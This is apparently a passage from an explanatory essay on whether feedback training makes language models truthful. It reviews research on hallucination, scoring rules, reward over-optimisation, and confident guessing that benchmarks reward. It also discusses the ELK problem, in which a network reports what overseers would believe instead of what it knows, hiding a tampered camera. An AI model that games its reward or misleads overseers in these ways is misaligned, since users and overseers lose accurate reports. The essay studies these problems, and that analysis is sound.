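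Readers of Goldberg's essay also objected that training on "Solo" might simply teach the model the film's name, as pretraining would have done, because fine-tuning usually changes the whole network. The model would then be repeating a fact it had learned, not guessing.

### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model trains on such facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question ten times, each time with a different set of sample questions and answers, and collected its most probable answer and 16 random ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36 per cent of the questions.

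The model's accuracy on the other facts varied. It always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, but only sometimes gave Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant training on new facts had made the model worse at using the facts it already knew.

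The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything and test accuracy had fallen, most of all where the share of unknown facts was high. A simple formula fitted the results well:

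test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of training set)

Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact raised it. Accuracy fell most in a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, this model scored 95.6 per cent after short training and 55.8 per cent after long training.

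The readers' objection is therefore half right. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but it does so slowly, and the model then makes more mistakes elsewhere, including on kinds of question that were missing from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge, as Schulman and Goldberg predicted.

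A fall in accuracy could mean that the model has learned to guess, or only that newly learned answers are displacing old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which makes the second explanation possible.

Two other experiments that Gekhman and colleagues discuss fit the guessing explanation better. Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on text that a pretrained model had written, either with or without retrieved documents. The text written with documents made the model less factual, probably because it contained facts that were new to the model. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, its reply resembles the replies to such questions in its fine-tuning data. If those replies are confident assertions,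 the model makes one too, so changing them should change how it responds to questions it can't answer.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown.

| Reply given for unknown facts | Length of training | Test questions answered (%) | Correct among those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Short | 100.0 | 43.0 |
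| The true answer | Long | 100.0 | 38.8 |
| "I don't know" | Short | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| "I don't know" | Long | 55.6 | 61.8 |

Out of 100 test questions, the model trained briefly on the true answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. When the training data had "I don't know" in place of those answers, the model got about 36 right and 22 wrong and declined to answer the other 41. With this change, long training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

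This supports Goldberg's account of the problem but not his claim that only reinforcement learning can solve it, since imitation alone taught the model to abstain. However, the examples had to match what this particular model knew. Finding that out meant sampling and checking the model's answers, which took more than 15 million runs. Feedback training gets the same information during training, because it scores answers the model has just given. The important difference seems to be that feedback automatically depends on what the model knows, while examples do so only if someone measures that knowledge first.

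The experiment tested one model on short answers and did not compare it with a feedback-trained model. Stopping training early also avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning on examples can improve or damage a model's use of its knowledge. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave a test accuracy of 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for facts that it always got right. The gain came mainly from other facts that it had known unreliably. All the examples had the same style, so the difference came from the choice of facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) sums up a common view that models learn facts in pretraining and mostly pick up style from supervised fine-tuning, but this result shows that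 the facts in the examples matter too.

### InstructGPT

In the well-documented case of InstructGPT, the same people and the same aims shaped both forms of training. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the models' answers for feedback training. The supervised set had about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then used the reward model to train the chat model on 31,000 prompts.

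Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that is "helpful, honest and harmless", a phrase they took from Askell and colleagues (2021). They saw no way to measure honesty, so they asked for truthfulness instead in their written instructions.

The instructions for the final evaluation defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. For example, a summary should not add details missing from the original. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." For most tasks, contractors were to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could prefer a less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful, the loss of truthfulness was slight, and the subject was not high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be.

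Contractors who labelled the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, the reverse of the order used in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that any other order in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation because these were "what we really care about".

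*Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), another talk by Schulman, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the aim and the result. For InstructGPT, the instructions given to contractors only approximated what the researchers wanted. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and usually only one of them judged a given comparison. The reward model correctly predicted their choices about 72 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent for contractors whose choices it hadn't trained on.

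The table compares the models after each stage. The first row comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced the models, and combines three model sizes. The other rows come from Ouyang and colleagues and cover only the largest model.

| Percentage of answers | Base (GPT-3) | Supervised fine-tuning | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With made-up details, in tasks based on a supplied text | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
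| True, on TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 51.5 | 71.2 |
| True and informative, on TruthfulQA | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |

(Ouyang and colleagues put the feedback-trained models' rate of made-up details at 21 per cent, not 17.2.)

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The base model got few of them right. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative, so most of the gain came from answers that avoided false claims by saying little. After feedback training, nearly all of the true answers were also informative, but the smallest feedback-trained model did slightly worse than the base model of the same size.

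In tasks based on a supplied text, feedback training had the opposite effect. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced the rate of made-up details to 7.8 per cent. Feedback training more than doubled it, though the rate stayed well below the base model's. One reader of Goldberg's essay cited this result against the claim that imitation causes hallucination and feedback cures it. But Goldberg's argument excludes tasks where the model is given the facts, and on TruthfulQA, which doesn't supply them, feedback training did much better.

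InstructGPT is still only moderate evidence for Goldberg's view. The feedback-trained models learned from example answers first and then from rankings, so they had more human guidance than models trained only on examples. TruthfulQA also tests popular myths more than obscure facts like the name of a spin-off film, and a model can do better on myths just by no longer imitating people who believe them.

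Prioritizing helpfulness may explain the rise in made-up details. Raters who put helpfulness first could prefer a full answer with one invented detail to a sparse but accurate one. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a model with truthfulness as the priority, so their results don't show whether this explanation is right.

Another side effect, more closely related to honesty, was that the models hedged too much. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it missed the false premise, offering several theories and adding that there was no hard scientific evidence for them. Rewarding expressions of doubt can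 teach a model to express doubt where there is no reason for it, unless the scorer checks whether the doubt is justified.

The models could also decline to answer when instructed to. With a prompt that asked for "I have no comment" unless the answer was certain, 81.5 per cent of the largest InstructGPT model's answers were true, but only 49.4 per cent were both true and informative. For the base model, the figures were 57.0 and 22.6 per cent.

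### Feedback from written principles

InstructGPT's written instructions were for people, but developers have since given written principles to models too, and had the models do much of the rating. The best-known early version is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. A model first answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and revises it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the revisions. In the next stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, just as human choices would. Developers can therefore use the same list of principles to produce both examples and scores. In that paper, the principles were mainly about harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

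OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. It ranks possible answers to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This puts "I don't know" where Goldberg wanted it, between right and wrong. Whether a guess is worthwhile also depends on how far apart the scores are. The February 2025 edition also has a default rule that the model should not mislead users, either by stating falsehoods or by withholding information that would change their understanding. Explicit instructions can override this rule.

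Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is closer to the narrow sense of honesty. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Role-play and persuasive essays don't count as lies, because both sides understand they aren't sincere.

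The companies have described in outline how such texts enter training. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages, and that Claude itself uses it to produce training material, including model answers and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI first presented the Model Spec as guidance for researchers and for the people who label its data. Its paper *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a more direct route for safety policies, in which a judge model reads the relevant policy and scores answers by how well they comply. In these accounts, the companies don't say how much weight honesty gets relative to helpfulness in the final reward, a choice on which InstructGPT's raters and evaluators differed.

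A written principle can require a judge to prefer answers that are accurate and suitably confident, but it doesn't supply the facts, so a misinformed judge will mark down true answers just as a misinformed rater would. A rule against asserting what the model doesn't believe is even harder to enforce, because the judge normally sees only the model's output, not its internal representations.

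## What the rewards favour in theory

Training moves a model towards the behaviour that scores best, whatever the developer intends. In simple cases, we can work out by arithmetic what that behaviour is and whether it is truthful. These calculations describe where training would end if it worked perfectly. A real model may never get there, because its capacity and data are limited and it can only be rewarded for answers it happens to sample.

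### Next-word prediction

In pretraining, the score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. Take again the case where "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in 60 per cent of passages and with "Sydney" in 40 per cent. A model that gives Canberra a probability of p, and Sydney the rest, has an average loss of

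−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 if p is 0.5, 0.67 if p is 0.6, 0.98 if p is 0.9 and 1.85 if p is 0.99. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.6, which is why correction settles at the frequencies in the text. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule, because forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

Many natural scores are not proper. For example, an exact-match reward would average 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) here, which is highest when p is 1.

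Log loss favours a model that tracks facts when the facts help to predict what people write. Suppose half of the passages naming Australia's capital come from careful writers, who put "Canberra" 95 per cent of the time, and half from careless ones, who put it 25 per cent of the time. The overall frequency is then 60 per cent. A model that can't tell the two kinds of passage apart has a loss of 0.67 at best, while one that can gets down to 0.38. An efficient way to achieve the lower loss across thousands of topics is plausibly to represent what is true and, separately, how reliable the writer seems.

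But the better model gives "Sydney" a probability of 75 per cent in a careless writer's passage. It has learned more about Australia and the people who wrote its training text, and it repeats the common error where a writer is likely to make it. If every writer shared a misconception, and nothing else they wrote depended on the truth, learning the truth wouldn't reduce the loss.

### Why accurate text still produces false statements

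Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-trained base model will make some false statements even if every sentence it learned from is true. Their article is the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from real text, which is all valid, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E plausible falsehoods in total, it counts as calling a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The theorem is

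rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ E) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the 1/E line and the share of real text that those statements make up.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the falsehoods. There are E/10 of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model generates them at least 10 per cent of the time. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 20 per cent of real text. If δ is zero, the model gives 20 per cent of its probability to the statements it rejects. Valid statements account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. In total, the model generates falsehoods at least about 30 per cent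 of the time, twice its misclassification rate of 15 per cent.

Pretraining keeps δ small because log loss is a proper scoring rule. If the model gave the statements above the line 70 per cent of its probability when they made up 80 per cent of real text, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the loss. Training will make this adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

The theorem predicts few errors where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and many where there is none. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so if the training text never mentions it, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the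 training text, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text mentions each one many times. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know", but including both does not remove the problem.

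A model can also make errors because it can't represent the pattern. The preprint by Kalai, Vempala and colleagues gives the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. When it continues "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use the word "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

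A chat model can still avoid making false statements. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never makes one. But it predicts text poorly, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a good chat model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The confidence it states in its answers can still be well calibrated.

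The theorem applies to base models, so it explains why later training has something to correct. The birthday estimate also assumes that the facts have no pattern. Many real facts are partly predictable, as nationality is from a name, and a model can do better on those.

### What approval favours

Suppose a question has one plausible true answer and one plausible false one, and before feedback training the model gives them 60 and 40 per cent. The raters don't check facts, and the false answer reads slightly better, so its average approval is 0.8 compared with 0.7 for the true one. With average approval as the reward and a KL penalty with β at 0.1, the formula for the best model (old probability × exp(reward/β), rescaled) gives these weights:

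true answer: 0.6 × exp(7) = 658

false answer: 0.4 × exp(8) = 1,192

The false answer ends up at 64 per cent. If the raters check every answer, and approval becomes 0.9 for the true answer and 0.3 for the false one, the false answer falls to 0.2 per cent. If they check only some of the time, the percentage is between these two.

| Share of answers checked | Approval of true answer | Approval of false answer | Final probability of false answer |
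|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.80 | 64% |
| One in seven | 0.73 | 0.73 | 40% |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.55 | 5% |
| All | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.2% |

In this example, checking one answer in seven cancels out the false answer's better style, and checking more than that makes the true answer more likely than it was before training. This is fairly encouraging, since raters don't have to catch every error. But the calculation is just as sensitive to advantages for the false answer. With β at 0.1, an advantage of only 0.04 in average approval makes the false answer as likely as the true one.

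Training harder on the same ratings, by lowering β, doesn't help unless the raters check the answers. If nobody checks, halving β to 0.05 raises the false answer's share from 64 to 83 per cent. If raters check, a lower β brings that share even closer to zero. Reinforcement learning amplifies whatever difference the raters make between the two answers, so how strongly it favours the true one depends on how well they can tell which it is.

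That ability also varies by subject. The same raters' judgments could match the last row of the table for capital cities and the first row for drug interactions. A chat model trained on both would become more truthful about capital cities and less truthful about drug interactions.

### Over-optimisation

The calculation used the raters' actual approval, but in RLHF the score normally comes from a reward model, which only estimates that approval. Some answers therefore score higher than raters would rate them. This matters little when training makes small changes. For example, a program that picks the higher-scoring of two answers will usually pick the one raters would like more, but a program that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 is quite likely to pick an answer whose score is badly wrong.

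As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure rises and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward, and treats it as an extreme case of Goodhart's law. This law is popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

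Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than they could get from people, so a "gold-standard" reward model took the raters' place. Its choices served as training data for a second reward model, the proxy, and they then optimised language models against the proxy while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

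gold score = d × (a − b × ln(d))

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it had. The score peaks where ln(d) equals a/b − 1 and is back at its starting level where ln(d) equals a/b. So whatever the constants are, a model that goes about 2.7 times as far as the best distance loses everything it gained.

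DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't help and may have made over-optimisation worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which isn't necessarily related to accuracy.

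Training on real human preferences gives similar results. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first reward model to train a chat model and the second only to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, the chat model's score kept rising on the first reward model but not on the second. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model.

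A model's truthfulness can suffer from the reward model's errors about what raters prefer and from the raters' own errors about the world. A stronger KL penalty, more preference data or a combination of several reward models can reduce the damage from the first kind of error, but these measures don't stop the model from being rewarded for falsehoods that raters sincerely approve of. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold score stood for human preference, so even at the peak of their curve a model is only as truthful as those preferences make it.

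### When guessing pays

A checkable reward avoids both kinds of error, provided that the answer key is right. It raises a different issue, which is how to score a model that doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ, and "I don't know" 0. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − λ × (1 − p)

by giving it. This is above 0 only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, answering pays when the model is more than 50 per cent sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and a guess is always worthwhile. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing.

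A penalty discourages guessing only if abstaining avoids it. If an abstention scores a, the threshold for guessing becomes (a + λ)/(1 + λ). Many programs for checking mathematics give 1 for a match with the right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", which returns the threshold to 0.

The penalty for wrong answers determines which of Gekhman and colleagues' models scores higher. On 100 questions, the model that always answered got 43 right and 57 wrong, while the one that had learned to say "I don't know" got 36 right and 22 wrong. The first model scores higher without a penalty, but a penalty of 1 per error brings it down to −14 and leaves the second with 14. The two would tie at a penalty of only 0.2.

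Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why false statements survive the later stages of training. Their argument is mainly about the tests developers use to compare models, and only indirectly about the reward used in training. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores, so models that guess have an advantage even if no one rewards guessing deliberately. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer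 errors.

They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. To test this, they had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, this safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error is evidently not enough to make it abstain when it should.

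A model could also abstain more as the penalty rises without applying the threshold it was given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of open models.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that Kalai and colleagues' idea isn't new, and they acknowledge in their preprint that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading. School exams have penalised wrong answers for decades. The link with classification and the proposal to state the grading rule in the question are more original.

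A more serious difficulty is that Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the problem comes from the tests and how much from other causes. InstructGPT learned from raters' rankings, and the raters were free to prefer an honest "I don't know". If they preferred a confident invention, the cause was their own judgement, not a leaderboard. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model trained to imitate answers to unfamiliar questions learns to guess before any score is involved. Vempala has said that later training could in principle reduce such errors to zero. But the threshold calculation assumes that a model can tell how likely it is to be right, so a model that is 90 per cent sure of its false answers will still give them under almost any of these rules.

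Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude. It treats a biography with one wrong date like one that is wrong throughout, and it leaves out hedged answers. A finer approach is to have the model state its confidence and to score that with a proper scoring rule. For instance, the reward could be 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that score and the stated confidence. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time then earns 0.36 on average if it states 60 per cent confidence, and 0.20 if it states certainty. This reward still favours the answer most likely to be right, but it also favours being open about the doubt.

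### Reporting what a person would believe

All of these calculations compare particular answers, but a network also generalises from the answers it was trained on to new questions. Several ways of generalising can fit the same training data. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that one of them is to report what a person would believe.

Their example is an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the network must somehow have worked out that the camera would be tampered with. That information is inside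 the network, but people watching the video can't see it.

The obvious remedy is to also train the network to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so the developers train on those and hope the network will also answer correctly about the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways it might produce its answers. A "direct translator" translates what the network has computed about the scene into human terms. For example, if the network tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person would reach from watching the video.

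The translator and the simulator give identical answers on every scene that people understand, so they have the same loss and training on those scenes does not favour the translator. They differ on the scenes that matter most, where the camera has been tampered with and the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is safe.

Mistakes in the human answers lead training to favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. If people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 980. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same point to language models. If the answers used in training contain no mistakes, training rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for telling questioners what they already think is true.

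This argument is about what could happen, since Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails. They say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a translator or a simulator. They also think it plausible that translation is the more natural solution, because the network already needs a model of the scene. A simulator also needs a detailed model of human reasoning, which may be harder to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals that try to exploit this difference. One is to check whether a second network could predict human behaviour from the internal activity of the part that answers questions. If it could, that would suggest that this part was simulating people.

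The argument also depends on people supplying the labels. If the developers later open the vault and score the answers by what they find, the translator is right about the hidden thefts and the simulator is wrong. A checkable reward can therefore separate the two, but only on questions that people would get wrong and the checker gets right, so a test of facts that everyone knows can't separate them.

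### Competent agents and models of the world

Christiano and colleagues assume that the network has an accurate picture of the world and ask whether it will report that picture. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such a picture, which they call a world model. They define it as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation.

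The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment:

- it has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state completely
- the agent can get from any state to any other
- the probabilities don't change over time
- there are at least two possible actions

The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is now its permitted rate of failure. If the true probability of some outcome is P, then the agent's choices alone determine an estimate whose error is at most

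√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When an outcome has a probability of one half, an agent that always does as well as possible must estimate that probability to within 0.1 if it can handle goals of 51 steps, and to within 0.05 if it can handle goals of 201 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it handles long goals. At 51 steps, its estimate must be within 0.14.

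The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent choices. For example, suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes opens when pushed. At the start, the robot must commit to one of two goals, either having the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or having it open more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely one. Moving the dividing line until its choice changes shows roughly how often the door opens. The robot never has to state that number, but it couldn't choose so well without having the information in some form.

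This result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that achieves immediate results perfectly need not contain such a model, because its choices are compatible with any probabilities. In a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, the models they recovered were more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals, even though those agents failed completely at some goals.

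In the theorem's terms, when a chat model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. To model that environment, a system only has to represent that choosing a token adds it to the text. It doesn't need any facts about Australia. The theorem is more relevant when a model acts in the world over many steps, for example by operating a computer to book a journey. But such an agent sees only part of its environment, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what it would have to learn about the parts it can't see. The theorem therefore supports the idea that rewarding success at long and varied tasks pushes a system to represent the world, but it doesn't prove this for any existing chat model.

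The theorem doesn't support the idea that an agent with a world model will report what that model represents. The proof uses only the agent's choices and doesn't require the agent to say anything true. An agent whose goals include winning people's approval would need an accurate model of how people react, and that model would be as useful for finding a convincing falsehood as for explaining the truth. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or what it knows in any deeper sense. They suggest that people could extract the model from a capable agent's behaviour and use it to check the agent's plans without relying on what the agent says.

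## Philosophical arguments on whether feedback makes truth a goal

When a base model continues a careless travel writer's passage about Australia's capital with "Sydney", it makes a false statement, but this may be the best possible prediction. If a chat model tells a user that Sydney is the capital, most people would call it a mistake. Some philosophers think that feedback training makes the false answer a mistake by giving the model a standard that such answers fail to meet. Others think that the standard exists only for the model's users, or that feedback makes approval the standard instead of truth.

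In this debate, a thing can have a goal without anyone wanting that goal. A heart, for example, has the job of pumping blood and fails at that job if it stops, although it doesn't want anything. The question is whether saying true things, or representing the world correctly, can be a model's job in the same sense.

### Where a model's states get their function

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese characters, never to a dog or a tree. Harnad thought that programs that manipulate symbols had the same problem, so their symbols meant something only to the people reading them. Language models use vectors (lists of numbers), but they too learn only how pieces of text go together,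 so it is unclear whether anything inside them is about dogs or trees, apart from how people interpret it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions. One is that it carries information about that thing, which can come through other people. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on what others have said or written. Language models get information about the world in the same way, by learning from text written by people who deal with it.

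The second condition is that the state has the function of carrying the information. Carrying information alone leaves no room for error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. On the leading theory in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait has persisted. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive. Learning during one lifetime can select states in a similar way. A cell in the visual cortex has the function of detecting edges, so it misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

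Next-word prediction alone doesn't seem to make truth a model's goal, because a prediction's success depends only on which token comes next in a text. But a model may also have a broader task that it carries out by predicting tokens, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback training provides one. Raters rank answers partly by whether they are truthful, which depends on the world outside the text. They argue that the model thereby acquires "the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements". If its answer then names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model has failed at its own task and misrepresented the world.

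This argument does not require the model to be accurate. Prey animals often flee when there is no predator, because a false alarm does them little harm and a missed predator may kill them. Their alarm still represents a predator, even if it is usually wrong. In the same way, a model could have the function of stating facts and still hallucinate often. The argument is about what counts as an error, so it gives no reason to expect few errors.

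It also makes the history of training more important than physical contact with the world. In SayCan, a robotics project, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate system moves the robot. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to a robot doesn't help make its states about apples.

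The argument changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that feedback gives the model the function of producing true statements. In a 2025 revision, they attributed the function mainly to internal states, which training preserves because the information they carry helps the model answer accurately. They extended the argument to DPO, but restricted it to training in which factual accuracy is an explicit criterion and to the subjects where trainers emphasised it. They also argued, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. The abstract of the published article, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states the two conditions for internal states but doesn't mention human feedback. In a blog post about the article, however, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument.

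The change matters for truthfulness because a model whose function is to make true statements fails whenever it makes a false one. If the function belongs only to an internal state, such as one that tracks where Australia's parliament meets, that state can work perfectly while the model names the wrong city to the user. The later argument is easier to defend, but it supports conclusions about how the model represents the world more than conclusions about what it tells users.

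Critics have objected to the argument on several grounds. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relevant question is how representations connect to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that if language models can refer to things at all, they will do so through the relations among their representations rather than by bypassing them. On that view, feedback could at most adjust a structure that pretraining has already built. Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader of the blog post, rejects the whole approach. He compares a language model to a thermometer, which correlates with temperature without understanding it, and argues that adding more complicated causes makes no difference in principle.

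Stegemann's comparison is a good argument against saying that models understand what they write, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't say that. They point out that brain cells can represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks a harder question, which is how training a model differs from tuning an ordinary automatic controller until it behaves successfully. In both cases, people judge what counts as success. If there is no difference, the theory may still be right, but having a function tied to the world would be a much smaller achievement than it first appears.

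### Truth as the standard of belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational*, start from Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. People can learn about the world from things that have no beliefs, such as a dictionary or animal tracks in the snow. So although language models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, they may not, since knowing something involves believing it.

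Their answer depends on what makes a state defective. If someone imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant, the imagining isn't defective just because it is false. If they believe it, the belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives them useful confidence in the kitchen. Philosophers often summarise this by saying that belief aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues take this to be part of what a belief is, so they don't count a representation as a belief unless truth is its standard of correctness.

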